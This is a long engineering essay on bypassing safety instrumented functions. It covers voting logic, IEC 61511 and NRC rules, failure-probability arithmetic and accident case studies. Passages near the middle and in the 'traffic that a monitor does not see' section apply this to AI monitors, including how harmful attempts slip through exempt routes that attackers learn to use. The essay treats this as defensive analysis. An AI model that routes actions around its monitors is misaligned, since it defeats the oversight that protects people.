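The compensating measure has to match what the bypass removed. With two good sensors left on the tank, an operator who regularly compares their readings may be enough. If the tank has only one level switch, an operator has to take over the switch's whole function. If the liquid takes 20 minutes to rise from the trip level to the rim, the operator has that long to notice the rise, decide to act and close a working valve, so hourly gauge readings are too infrequent.

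The time limit forces a new decision if the job overruns. The controller could remove the bypass automatically at the deadline, but this might trip the plant, as automatic removal after a link failure might. A repeated alarm avoids that risk but again relies on people to act. Either way, the supervisor should have to reassess the risk before granting more time, because a plan that was reasonable for one shift may not be reasonable for a week.

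To restore normal operation, the technician must first connect the new sensor, reopen any valve that isolated it and check its reading against the other two. The operator removes the bypass and returns the key to normal only after that check. If the operator removes the bypass first, a half-connected sensor may produce a false vote.

Finally, someone has to check that the function works again. A technician can raise the new sensor to its trip point while the bypass is still on and confirm that the controller registers the signal. This proves that the sensor and wiring work, but the bypass is still blocking the sensor's vote. Once the bypass is removed, the operator therefore has to confirm that the controller reports no active bypass. On a 2oo3 group, the technician can do a better check by testing the new sensor again with the bypass off. One vote will not close the valve, and the controller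 will show whether it counted that vote.

### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, covers most of this sequence. Its second edition appeared in 2016, and the IEC amended it in 2017. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016), a review written shortly before the second edition was published, describes several new rules on bypasses, a topic the 2003 first edition treated much more lightly.

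| Stage | Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | 10.3 | State the requirements for bypasses, including how operators will clear them. |
| Design | 11.8 | Alert the operator to any bypass, through an alarm or a procedure. Restrict forced signals with procedures and access controls. |
| Design | 11.8.4 | Define the longest time the safety system may be in bypass while the process runs. |
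| Design | 11.8.5 | Provide compensating measures that keep operation safe during the bypass. |
| Operation | 16.2.2 | Write procedures for diagnosing faults, making repairs and revalidating the system. |
| Operation | 16.2.6 | Train operators on the safety system in their area. |
| Operation | 16.2.9 | Monitor failures, including those of equipment used in compensating measures. |
| Maintenance | 16.2.12 | Identify the necessary spare parts and keep them available. |
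| Maintenance | 16.3.1.4 | Carry out a proof test after every repair. |
| Maintenance | 16.3.1.7 | Control and review any decision to postpone a proof test. |

When the time limit and compensating measures for a bypass are part of the design, engineers have to decide before the plant starts up what an operator will do while a given sensor is out. If the operator's only option is to read a gauge, the engineers have to install one. A maintenance supervisor who first considers the question during a breakdown can use only the equipment already installed.

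Derbyshire connects the rule on spare parts to the reliability calculations. Engineers often assume that a repair takes eight hours, which he calls overly optimistic. If the replacement sensor has to come from a supplier three weeks away, the bypass may last more than 60 times as long as the calculation assumed. The calculated PFD therefore applies only to a plant that keeps the necessary spares in stock.

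Derbyshire also complains that requirements specifications often read like reports. A technician beside a tank may have to leaf through 25 pages of project history to find what they need for a proof test, and will probably give up. The second edition requires the specification to be clear, precise and maintainable. He welcomes the change but admits that these qualities are hard to verify.

Clause 16.2.9, on monitoring, addresses failures of equipment such as portable gauges and temporary alarms, which may be left out of the normal testing schedule because they are used only during bypasses. If the plant doesn't record these failures, the people doing the next risk assessment will rely on equipment that didn't work last time.

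### What voting becomes with a channel out

When technicians take one channel out of a voting group, the logic still needs a value for that channel's vote. The designer can have the logic count the channel as silent, so that it never votes for the protective action, or as tripped, so that it always does.

In a group that needs M votes from N channels (MooN), if one channel cannot vote, the M votes must come from the other N − 1 channels, so the logic becomes Moo(N − 1). If that channel is tripped instead, it counts as one vote, and the group needs only M − 1 more from the remaining channels, which is (M − 1)oo(N − 1).

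| Normal rule | Missing channel counted as silent | Missing channel counted as tripped |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 1oo1 | The protective action happens at once |
| 2oo2 | No protection | 1oo1 |
| 2oo3 | 2oo2 | 1oo2 |
| 2oo4 | 2oo3 | 1oo3 |

Technicians can put a channel under maintenance "in trip", which counts it as tripped, or "in bypass", which counts it as silent. Putting it in trip generally favours safety, because fewer of the remaining channels have to detect a danger to stop the plant. Bypass favours keeping the plant running, because a single false signal is less likely to stop it.

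Suppose the tank has three sensors, and the safety system acts when any two detect a problem. If technicians bypass one sensor for maintenance, the system can act only when both remaining sensors detect a problem, so a hidden failure in either one disables it. If they set the sensor to "trip" instead, the system counts it as already detecting a problem, so a false signal from either remaining sensor can set it off.

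A fourth channel makes the choice much easier. A 2oo4 group with one channel in bypass becomes 2oo3, which still tolerates one channel failing to trip or tripping falsely. The NRC considered this arrangement for older reactors, with key-operated bypass switches on each channel so that the system would run as two out of three during a test. The plant pays for a fourth set of instruments mainly so that staff can work on one set without rushing.

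A 2oo2 pair is the most dangerous to bypass. If the logic still requires two votes while one channel is bypassed, the protective action cannot happen, even when the remaining channel detects the danger and displays it. An engineer can avoid this by having the controller switch to 1oo1 during a bypass, which amounts to counting the bypassed channel as tripped.

The company with three monitors on its server agent faces the same choice when it updates the reviewing model. Suppose the monitors vote 2oo3, with the earlier miss rates of 10 per cent for the classifier and 70 per cent for the rule checker, and independent errors. If the software counts the missing model as not flagging anything, both remaining monitors have to flag a command to hold it, and 73 per cent of dangerous commands get through. If it counts the model as flagging everything, either remaining monitor can hold a command, and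 only 7 per cent get through, but every false alarm from either one also holds up a harmless command. Under the 1oo3 rule, counting the missing model as tripped would stop the agent.

### The nuclear rules

Depending on when they were licensed, American reactors follow either IEEE 603, a safety-system standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, or the older IEEE 279. IEEE 603 treats operating and maintenance bypasses separately because a control system can often determine automatically when an operating bypass should end.

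During start-up, for example, a reactor has a trip set at a very low neutron level. Operators block this trip once power rises past a fixed value, because it would otherwise stop the reactor on its way to normal operation. Section 6.6 of the standard requires the safety system to override such a bypass automatically when plant conditions again require the protection. If power falls back below the fixed value, the system restores the trip, so operators don't have to remember to do it.

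Section 6.7 of IEEE Standard 603, on maintenance bypass, sets conditions on the equipment that stays in service, because no instrument measures whether a technician has finished a repair. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2009*, a rule proposed in 2015, compares two versions of the section.

The 1991 edition requires the safety system to remain able to do its job while part of its sensing and logic equipment is in bypass. The rest must still meet the single-failure criterion, under which no single failure may prevent the protective action. A 2oo4 group with one channel in bypass meets the criterion. A 2oo3 group does not, because the remaining 2oo2 pair fails if either channel does. If the third channel is put in trip instead of bypass, the group becomes 1oo2 and meets the criterion.

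A one-out-of-two system cannot keep the plant running and still meet the single-failure criterion while technicians work on one channel. Putting that channel in trip shuts the plant down, and bypassing it leaves only one channel. The 1991 edition therefore exempts these systems from the criterion during the bypass if the operator can otherwise show acceptable reliability, for instance because the bypass is too short to make much difference.

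The 2009 edition is looser. The remaining equipment "should" meet the criterion, where the earlier edition used "shall", and a note that applies to any equipment, whatever its voting rule, replaces the exception. The note calls for a short bypass, additional measures or both. But notes in IEEE standards are not binding, so on a strict reading the edition replaced a requirement with advice. The NRC judged the 1991 wording more conservative and proposed to adopt the 2009 edition while keeping the older section 6.7 in force.

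The proposal did not become law. In February 2016 the commissioners directed the NRC staff to develop a broader strategy for modernising its rules on digital instruments, and the regulations still named the 1991 edition almost ten years later. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes to adopt the 2018 edition, which would be optional for existing plants and mandatory for new applicants. The proposed text limits how part of the section on common cause failure applies but sets no special condition on maintenance bypass, so the agency seems to have stopped insisting on the 1991 wording.

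Operators also need to know which equipment is out of service. Regulatory Guide 1.47, which the NRC first issued in 1973, recommends an automatic display in the control room that shows when a safety system is bypassed or deliberately taken out of service. The recommendation applies to any bypass that disables a redundant part of the system and that operators expect to use both more than once a year and at times when the plant needs the system. Operators should also be able to switch on each indicator by hand to show rarer cases, such as a disconnected wire.

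The guide extends the display to supporting systems. If maintenance cuts off the cooling water to an emergency pump, the pump would fail when needed, even though it has not been bypassed in the ordinary sense and its own switches all look normal. The display should therefore show the pump's safety system as unavailable. To design such a display, engineers must know what each safety system depends on.

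### Logic that nobody had analysed

Engineers usually look for such dependencies with a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component can fail and traces the consequences. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-81* (1997) describes five cases, at four reactors, in which this analysis had missed something. In each case the operator worked out on paper, rather than learning from an accident, that a particular combination of events would defeat the protection.

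Crystal River Unit 3 and Three Mile Island Unit 1 used two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting among three channels to start the emergency cooling equipment. Two battery-backed supplies powered the three channels, so one supply fed two of them, enough to decide the vote by itself.

If that supply failed during a major leak, the emergency equipment would still start. But operators later have to cancel the start signal to control the pumps and valves themselves. At Three Mile Island, they would need to reduce the pumps' flow and switch them from a storage tank to the water collected at the bottom of the reactor building. The circuit for cancelling the signal used the same power supply as the two dead channels, so the operators could not have cancelled it. At Crystal River, some injection valves would have stayed open, and if the leak was in one of the injection pipes, the core might not have received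 enough cooling.

In these cases, the danger came from the lack of a bypass. Both operators rewrote their emergency procedures so that staff could recognise the situation and work around it. According to the NRC, the same problem could exist at any plant that feeds a similar 2oo3 arrangement from only two supplies.

At Waterford Unit 3 and Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2, leaving a channel in trip, which is supposed to be the safe choice, created a risk. The plants' emergency pumps first draw from a storage tank, then switch to water collected in the containment building when the tank runs low. The operating rules allowed one of the channels measuring the tank's level to stay in trip, where it counted as a vote to switch. If a second channel then failed during a leak, the logic could count two votes and switch the pumps too early, possibly before enough water had collected.

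A similar combination could have sent emergency feedwater to a damaged steam generator. After a pipe break, the protection system compares pressures and is supposed to cut off water to the broken side. It might not do so if one pressure channel were in trip and another had failed.

For these functions, acting too early was dangerous, so the usual assumption about tripped channels, that an unnecessary action only interrupts production, did not hold. Putting a channel in trip had moved the system one vote closer to a harmful action, and one more failure could trigger it.

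In the last case, at Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2, four channels voted 2oo4, with two on each of two power divisions. With one channel in bypass, the group could fail to act, even though 2oo3 voting tolerates the loss of one channel. If the plant lost outside power and one division's direct-current supply failed, both of that division's channels would go dead. If the bypassed channel was in the other division, only one working channel would remain, and the vote required two.

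When a channel loses power, its signal falls to zero, so whether it votes to trip depends on what it measures. A channel that trips on a falling value, such as low pressure, will vote, but one that trips on a rising value, such as high pressure in the containment building, will not. The plant's analysis covered the first case but missed the second, so the systems that isolate the containment, spray it with water and supply emergency feedwater could all have failed to start automatically.

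The plant had originally limited such a bypass to 48 hours because a power failure affecting several channels was unlikely to happen in that time. In April 1995 the NRC approved a change that allowed the bypass to last "until the next cold shutdown", which could be about 270 times as long at a plant that shuts down every 18 months. The reviewers had concluded from the faulty analysis that a bypass and a single failure together could not block a required action.

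The operator found the mistake in October 1996, almost 19 months later, and restored the 48-hour limit. It planned to change the hardware by 1999 so that one channel could again stay in bypass indefinitely, this time without losing the safety function. Because the original limit did not depend on the analysis being complete, it had protected the plant against a flaw that the analysis missed.

### Testing in bypass or in trip

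For routine tests, the choice between bypass and trip affects the plant every month, and both sides have good arguments.

Testing a channel in trip preserves the single-failure criterion for a three-channel group and makes many mistakes obvious. If a technician testing channel A in trip accidentally pressurizes channel B's sensor, channel B supplies the second vote and the plant shuts down. If channel A is in bypass instead and the technician isolates channel B by mistake, only channel C is left. The logic still needs two votes, so the group can no longer shut the plant down, and nothing reveals the mistake.

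Supporters of testing in bypass can point out that the shutdown in the first case creates a demand on other safety equipment. Also, if technicians test each of three channels for four hours a month, the group spends 144 hours a year with one channel out. At the earlier illustrative rate of 0.01 false signals per channel per year, running as 1oo2 during those hours would roughly double the group's spurious trips. The real increase is probably larger, because technicians at work cause false signals that this rate does not include.

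The cases in the information notice show that both general rules have exceptions. A tripped channel is not always safe, and a bypassed one may leave less redundancy than the voting table indicates. Deciding to trip or bypass a channel therefore requires analyzing the actual power supplies and the effects of a false action.

With four properly separated channels, the case for testing in bypass is stronger, because the remaining 2oo3 group still meets the single-failure criterion and resists false signals. With three, the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 and the risk of a hidden mistake are both reasons to test in trip instead. The exception is functions whose false action is dangerous, such as the early switch of the pumps, for which even a four-channel group should not stay in trip for long.

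Repairs can take much longer than tests. The plant risks an expensive shutdown every day that a channel is in trip, so managers have a strong reason to repair it. A channel in bypass causes no inconvenience, so without a time limit its repair can be put off for months.

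## How much protection a bypass removes

A supervisor setting a time limit on a bypass permit needs to know how much protection each hour of bypass removes. The supervisor can estimate this using the probability of failure on demand (PFD), because time in bypass adds to it directly.

### A single monitor

The level switch on the petrol tank, tested once a year, has a PFD of 4.4 × 10⁻³. Let b be the fraction of the year that it spends in bypass. During that fraction it misses every demand, so its PFD is 1. During the remaining fraction, 1 − b, it has its usual PFD. The average over the year is therefore

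average PFD = b + (1 − b)PFD

*Using IE and IPL Failure Rates to Establish Maximum Out of Service* (Bridges and Massello, 2025), a paper from a process-safety consultancy, derives the same formula. Hidden failures already leave this switch unable to act for about 38 hours in an average year, so bypassing it for another 38 hours roughly doubles its probability of failure on demand (PFD).

| Bypass per year | Average PFD | Safety integrity level |
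|---|---|---|
| none | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| 8 hours | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| 49 hours | 1.0 × 10⁻² | limit of SIL 2 |
| 80 hours | 1.35 × 10⁻² | SIL 1 |
| 8 days | 2.6 × 10⁻² | SIL 1 |

Setting the average PFD to 10⁻² and solving for b gives a limit of (0.01 − 0.0044)/(1 − 0.0044), or 0.0056 of a year, about 49 hours.

Bridges and Massello would allow this switch to be bypassed for eight days. They round every PFD to a power of ten because, they argue, most failure data support nothing finer, and they let a bypass continue until the average PFD would round up to the next power. A nominal PFD of 0.01 can then rise to about 0.032. This limit may suit a plant with rough safety calculations, but a plant that has claimed SIL 2 for the switch would lose that claim after two days.

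Bridges and Massello also let each company decide whether to average over one year or over the whole test interval, which can be five years. Averaging over five years raises the allowed bypass time from eight days to 40. The average is the same as for eight days every year, but the protection is missing for 11 per cent of the year in which the repair happens. Bridges and Massello use the one-year basis, and they insist that a plant never bypass two layers of protection against the same accident at once.

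Kenexis suggests estimating a plant's expected bypass time from its design assumptions. In its example, a plant has 100 safety instruments, each fails once in 20 years and each repair takes 72 hours. That makes five repairs and 360 hours of bypass a year, or 3.6 hours per instrument, which is well below the limit for the level switch. But this counts only repairs. According to the NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), a guide to outage times at reactors, staff may take a component out of service three to ten times as often as it fails. If the same held for the 100 instruments, and every job took 72 hours, each would spend 11 to 36 hours a year in bypass.

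### Testing too often

Proof tests also use up bypass time. Suppose each test disables the switch for s hours while the tank stays in use. With L as the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T as the time between tests, the average PFD is approximately

LT/2 + s/T

Longer test intervals raise the first term and lower the second. If each test takes four hours, monthly testing gives the switch a PFD of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is worse than the 4.8 × 10⁻³ from yearly testing. The earlier figure of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ for monthly testing assumed that tests take no time. The sum is smallest when T equals the square root of 2s/L, which here means a test about every four months and a PFD of 2.8 × 10⁻³.

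A second channel largely removes this conflict, since one switch can stay in service while a technician tests the other. Testing still causes wear, which the NRC also considered when it reviewed test intervals for reactor trip systems.

### A voting group

A bypass costs a two-out-of-three (2oo3) group much less. With the missing sensor counted as silent, the group votes 2oo2, and its PFD during the bypass is 8.8 × 10⁻³ instead of the usual 7.7 × 10⁻⁵. The average is

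b × 8.8 × 10⁻³ + (1 − b) × 7.7 × 10⁻⁵

With one sensor out for 80 hours a year, the group's average PFD is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the normal figure. If each of the three sensors is out for 80 hours in turn, the group runs on two sensors for 240 hours a year and the average is four times the normal figure. That is still far below the PFD of a single switch that never goes into bypass. Counting the missing sensor as tripped would leave the average almost unchanged but cause more spurious trips.

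These figures leave out failures that share a common cause. If 5 per cent of each sensor's dangerous failures disable all three sensors at once, the group's average probability of failure on demand is 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ before any bypass. Bypassing one sensor for 80 hours adds about as much as before, so the average rises by a quarter instead of doubling.

Because of common causes, the reason for the bypass also matters. If a technician removes one of two switches for planned work, the chance that the other has a hidden failure is the usual 0.4 per cent. If the first switch has failed, the same cause may have disabled the other, and the chance rises to at least 5 per cent. In its guide, the NRC tells reactor operators to calculate the two cases differently. A technician at the tank can find out whether the second switch works by testing it before starting work on the first.

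Bypassing a whole redundant group at once loses most of the benefit of redundancy. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), India's edition of the guidance to the first version of IEC 61511, notes that some plants like to bypass both sensors of a 1oo2 pair together, and calls for measures to keep the risk tolerable if they do. Suppose each sensor needs four hours of work. Working on both together leaves the tank unprotected for four hours and adds 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ to the average PFD. Working on one after the other takes eight hours but adds only 4 × 10⁻⁶, less than a hundredth as much.

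### When demands come during the bypass

All these averages give every hour equal weight, which works only if a demand is equally likely at any time. The poster *Using Time At Risk to set time limit for bypassing an IPL* (2022) counts bypass time as a fraction of the year. It assumes that demands come once a year or less, as it estimates they do in more than 95 per cent of accident scenarios. But rare demands can still cluster, and start-up is a common time for both upsets and bypasses. *Accounting for Human Error Probability in SIL Verification* lists a 2008 accident at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, where staff had bypassed a safety function to make start-up go more smoothly.

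Maintenance and testing can also cause demands. A technician who opens the wrong valve may send liquid towards the tank whose switch a colleague has just disconnected. The NRC's guide notes that reactor risk models don't usually separate upsets caused by tests from other upsets, but that a decision about test intervals may require separating them.

The correction is to replace the fraction of hours with the fraction of demands. Let d be the share of all demands that arrive during a bypass:

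PFD weighted by demands = d + (1 − d)PFD

Suppose the level switch is in bypass for only eight hours a year, during start-up, but one demand in 20 comes in those hours. Counting hours gives a probability of 5.3 × 10⁻³ that the switch fails to act on a demand. Counting demands gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0044, or 5.4 × 10⁻², about ten times as much. If demands come once in ten years, the expected interval between overflows is about 185 years, not the 1,900 years calculated from hours.

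If demands are k times as frequent during the bypass as at other times, then d = kb/(1 − b + kb), so an engineer who knows k roughly can estimate d. In the example, k is about 58, which is high but not absurd for a phase in which operators open and close most of the valves on the site.

The same formula shows how to reduce the protection a bypass removes. If the pipeline delivers nothing while the technician works, and nothing else can fill the tank, d is zero and the bypass removes no protection, however long it lasts. For similar reasons, the NRC asks whether reactor operators plan to take equipment out of service when forecasters expect bad weather.

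### Allowed outage times at reactors

Reactor operators use a version of this calculation to decide how long equipment may stay out of service before the plant has to shut down or take some other prescribed action. They start from the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per year that would damage the reactor's fuel. A computer model of the plant gives one value for normal operation and a higher one with, say, an emergency pump out of service. The cost of a single outage is

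(frequency with the pump out − normal frequency) × duration of the outage

In its 2011 guide the NRC considers the cost of an outage small if it is below 10⁻⁶, one chance in a million of core damage. A separate limit of 10⁻⁷ applies to accidents with a large early release of radioactivity. (The NRC issued a further revision of the guide in January 2021.)

Suppose the core damage frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year normally and 7 × 10⁻⁵ with the pump out. The difference is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, so the operator reaches the limit after 10⁻⁶/(5 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.02 years, or 7.3 days. Operators normally choose from a standard list of times, such as 24 hours, 72 hours, 7 days and 14 days, so they would choose 7 days for this pump.

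This limit applies to each outage separately, and the plant's operating rules don't usually restrict the number of outages. Ten week-long outages in a year would each meet the limit, but together they would add about 10⁻⁵, half the plant's normal yearly risk. The NRC therefore also looks at the change in the yearly average. Longer outages are also more likely to overlap, and having two pumps out for a few hours may make the risk very high during that time while barely changing the yearly average. Operators have to identify such combinations in advance and prevent them.

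The protection lost to a bypass can be very small. NRC's *Issue 112 Westinghouse RPS Surveillance Frequencies and Out Service Times* describes a proposal to let operators bypass a failed channel for four hours instead of two while they tested another. Together with several other changes, this would have raised the probability that the trip system fails on demand by an estimated 4 × 10⁻⁷ and added an estimated one core melt per 20 million reactor-years.

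Outage times and test intervals also depend on each other. For reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC agreed to let operators test the trip instruments every six months instead of every month if they put a failed channel in trip after 48 hours. The owners wanted to keep their unlimited outage time. With one of four channels bypassed, the other three vote 2oo3, and their PFD grows with the square of the test interval. By that formula, a test interval six times as long makes the PFD 36 times higher, so an indefinite bypass that was harmless under monthly tests may not be under six-monthly ones.

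To accept a request, the NRC requires evidence that enough redundancy remains as well as these numbers, because the model leaves out causes of failure that nobody has thought of. Shutting down also carries risk, particularly if the broken equipment is needed to cool the reactor afterwards, so an operator may compare the risk of continuing to run with the risk of shutting down.

### What a compensating measure is worth

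A compensating measure reduces the cost of a bypass by a factor equal to its own probability of failure, c. The formula becomes

average PFD = bc + (1 − b)PFD

If an operator watches the tank gauge during 80 hours of bypass and would fail to stop one overflow in ten, the average PFD falls from 1.35 × 10⁻² to 5.3 × 10⁻³, the same as for eight hours of bypass with nobody watching. If the operator would fail to stop half of the overflows, the average PFD is 8.9 × 10⁻³, just low enough to keep the switch in SIL 2. Where demands cluster, d replaces b in this calculation too.

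The least reliable term in this estimate is c, the probability that the operator fails, because it is usually a guess about how a tired person will perform at night. It also has to be the probability of failure in the situation that creates the demand. If a power cut can both start an overflow and turn off the gauge, the operator's record on ordinary days doesn't show how likely they are to miss that overflow.

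For one-time extensions, the NRC allows the added risk from an outage to reach 10⁻⁵, ten times the usual limit, if the operator has effective compensating measures. The higher limit is a decision about how much risk to tolerate and is not evidence that such measures cut risk tenfold. In the same guide, the NRC warns against relying on them too heavily or being optimistic about how well staff will carry them out. If an operator quantifies the benefit, the NRC wants the risk calculated with and without the measures, and it does not give credit for precautions the plant already counts elsewhere.

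Among other measures, the NRC suggests testing the remaining equipment just before the work starts. In the 2oo3 group, the two remaining sensors have an average PFD of 8.8 × 10⁻³ because either may have been in a failed state for months. If a technician tests both immediately before an 80-hour bypass, only failures during those 80 hours count, and the PFD during the bypass drops by a factor of about 110, to 8 × 10⁻⁵. This assumes that the test finds every fault and the technician leaves both sensors working.

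### Traffic that a monitor does not see

An AI monitor can work perfectly and still leave part of the system unprotected, because it is permanently bypassed for any inputs, outputs or workloads that don't go through it. Developers may exempt these on purpose, to save computing or avoid false alarms, or may leave them unconnected by mistake.

Let w be the share of harmful attempts that fall in exempt traffic, and m the monitor's miss rate on the traffic it does see. All of the exempt attempts get through, and so does a fraction m of the others:

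total miss rate = w + (1 − w)m

This is the demand-weighted bypass formula with different letters. If m is 1 per cent and w is 2 per cent, the total miss rate is 2.98 per cent, about three times the monitor's own. The table compares this with adding a second monitor that also misses 1 per cent and covers the same traffic, and whose errors are independent of the first's.

| Harmful attempts in exempt traffic | One monitor | Two monitors | Perfect monitoring of covered traffic |
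|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 0.11% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 2.98% | 2.01% | 2% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 20.0% | 20% |

Even perfect monitoring of the covered traffic cannot bring the total below w, so adding a poor monitor to the exempt traffic may lower the total more. If w is 2 per cent, a crude classifier that misses 30 per cent of the harmful exempt attempts would lower the total to 1.6 per cent, while perfect monitoring of the covered traffic alone would leave it at 2 per cent.

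Developers can easily measure what share of their traffic is exempt, but w, the share of harmful attempts that are exempt, can be much larger. A company might exempt one request in 1,000, from a few accounts it trusts, while a fifth of the harmful attempts come from those accounts because someone has stolen a password. The monitor's measured miss rate would still be 1 per cent, because it covers only the traffic the monitor checks. To estimate w, somebody has to search a sample of the exempt traffic for harm.

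Attackers can also change w. Suppose that w starts at 2 per cent, and that one in ten of the people whom the monitor blocks then finds the exempt route and retries through it. Of every 100 attackers, about three succeed at first and nearly ten more succeed on the second attempt, which raises the share who get through from 3 per cent to almost 13. Improving the monitor on the covered traffic would stop almost none of those ten, because it already blocked their first attempts.

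## Accidents in which protection was disabled

Accident investigators often find that some protection was out of service when the danger arose. They then have to judge how much difference this made, because the accident may have had another main cause. In the five cases below, the missing protection ranged from almost irrelevant to decisive.

### Three Mile Island: valves left closed

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines blocked the flow. The plant's licence did not allow it to run with those valves closed.

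Staff had closed the valves for a test two days earlier and probably forgot to reopen them, although nobody confirmed this. The plant had two lines in case one failed, but the same oversight probably left both blocked.

Fourteen seconds into the Three Mile Island accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps were running. He did not notice the two lights showing that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why he missed the other. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, a shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Staff also made no systematic check of the valves when shifts changed, so several crews took over the plant without finding that the valves were closed.

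An operator opened the valves after eight minutes. The commission concluded that the delay added to the confusion but did not significantly affect the outcome. The serious damage came from a relief valve that stuck open and let the reactor's cooling water escape for more than two hours. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply to the core.

The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a block valve on the same pipe. The plant's procedures required closing it when the pipe was hotter than 130°F. The pipe had been well above that temperature before the accident, but the valve was still open. The Kemeny Commission attributed the accident to a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures, including poor training.

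### Buncefield: a switch left inoperable

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot. The tank had a gauge for staff to watch and an independent high-level switch to stop the flow automatically. *Buncefield*, the official report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators of major hazard sites, identifies the failure of both as the immediate cause of the overflow.

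The gauge stuck at about three in the morning, so the control room's screen showed a steady level while the tank kept filling. The ordinary high-level alarms used the same gauge, so the fault effectively disabled them too, according to a causal map from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The independent switch should still have closed the inlet, but nobody had padlocked its test lever in the working position, and it did not act. Petrol began to overflow about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck, and the vapour exploded less than half an hour later. The explosions and fire injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

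*CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) traces the chain of companies between the depot and the switch's manufacturer, TAV. TAV supplied the switch and its manual to an installation company, Motherwell, which built the shutdown system for the customer. TAV knew what the padlock was for and required technicians to replace it after each test, but the people who installed and used the switch did not understand why.

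Everyone on the site, however, knew about the gauge. It had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August, and neither the managers nor the maintenance contractors dealt with the cause. Staff stopped logging the fault and used alarm clocks to time how long a tank took to fill. The alarm clocks let the depot keep running with a bad gauge and concealed how much it now depended on the switch. The gauge was failing about once a week, whereas a designer might expect the ordinary controls to fail once in ten years. Not every failure came while the tank was nearly full.

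A working switch would have stopped the flow, so there is a strong case that the lack of one was a main cause. The investigators also blamed the site's management for letting both faults persist.

### Chernobyl: protections disconnected for a test

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of its emergency power supply. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, the diesel generators would need time to start if the station lost outside power, and the staff wanted to find out whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until then.

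At Chernobyl, the staff disconnected the emergency core cooling system so that it would not pump cold water into the reactor during the test. The written test programme called for this, so they all knew about it. The grid controller then asked the station to keep generating, and the reactor ran for about 11 hours with the system disconnected. The staff also blocked an automatic trip that would have shut the reactor down when its turbines stopped, so that they could repeat the test.

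The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986), the first international assessment of the Chernobyl accident, relied on what Soviet experts told the agency. It mainly blamed operators for breaking rules and disabling protections, and it concluded that the turbine trip would have saved the reactor if it had been left on.

The IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety, INSAG, revised this view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. The disconnected cooling system had not affected how the accident began or developed. The operating rules had allowed the staff to block the turbine trip at such low power. INSAG now gave much more weight to the reactor's design, especially to two features that its operators did not fully understand:

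- When cooling water in the core turned to steam, the reactor's power tended to rise, which produced more steam.
- The control rods had graphite ends. If a rod started from far outside the core, its graphite displaced water at the bottom as it came in, and the power there rose before the rest of the rod could reduce it.

Because of the second feature, an emergency shutdown could cause a surge in power. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40, and alarms for rapidly rising power went off three seconds later. The danger was greatest when few rods were in the core. The operating rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods, but calculations made after the accident suggest that only eight remained. The operators could not have known this because the station's computer needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the figure,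 and no automatic protection enforced the minimum.

According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), the IAEA's summary of INSAG-7, INSAG stood by its earlier general conclusions about the causes. It still considered human error a major element and saw the reactor's long operation without emergency cooling as a sign of a poor safety culture. In *Nuclear Engineering International*, Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, disputed some of INSAG-7's technical explanations and blamed the reactor's designers.

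The disconnected protections contributed less to the Chernobyl accident than people believed in 1986. The early account was appealing because disabling a safety system looks like a cause, and the Soviet experts who supplied it had reason to blame the operators rather than the reactor.

### Deepwater Horizon: a silenced alarm

On 20 April 2010, gas escaped from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers. Three months later Michael Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal inquiry that the general alarm had been set to "inhibited". In this mode a detector could still report fire or gas to the control panel, but it did not set off the rig-wide alarm.

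Williams said he had discovered the setting about a year before he testified. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), he was told managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. He complained repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion. His supervisors replied that they had orders to leave the alarm inhibited, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

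The rig's owner, Transocean, disputed that safety systems had been disabled. It pointed to the rig's hundreds of fire and gas alarms, to crew members who said they had heard alarms, and to an inspection that month that had found the gas detectors in order. Fox News reported from Williams's testimony that the general alarm did not trigger and that workers had to warn others by loudspeaker. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the general alarm can stay silent even when every detector works and some local alarms sound. Inhibiting the general alarm meant that someone on the bridge had to check the panel, judge whether the danger was real and wake everyone else.

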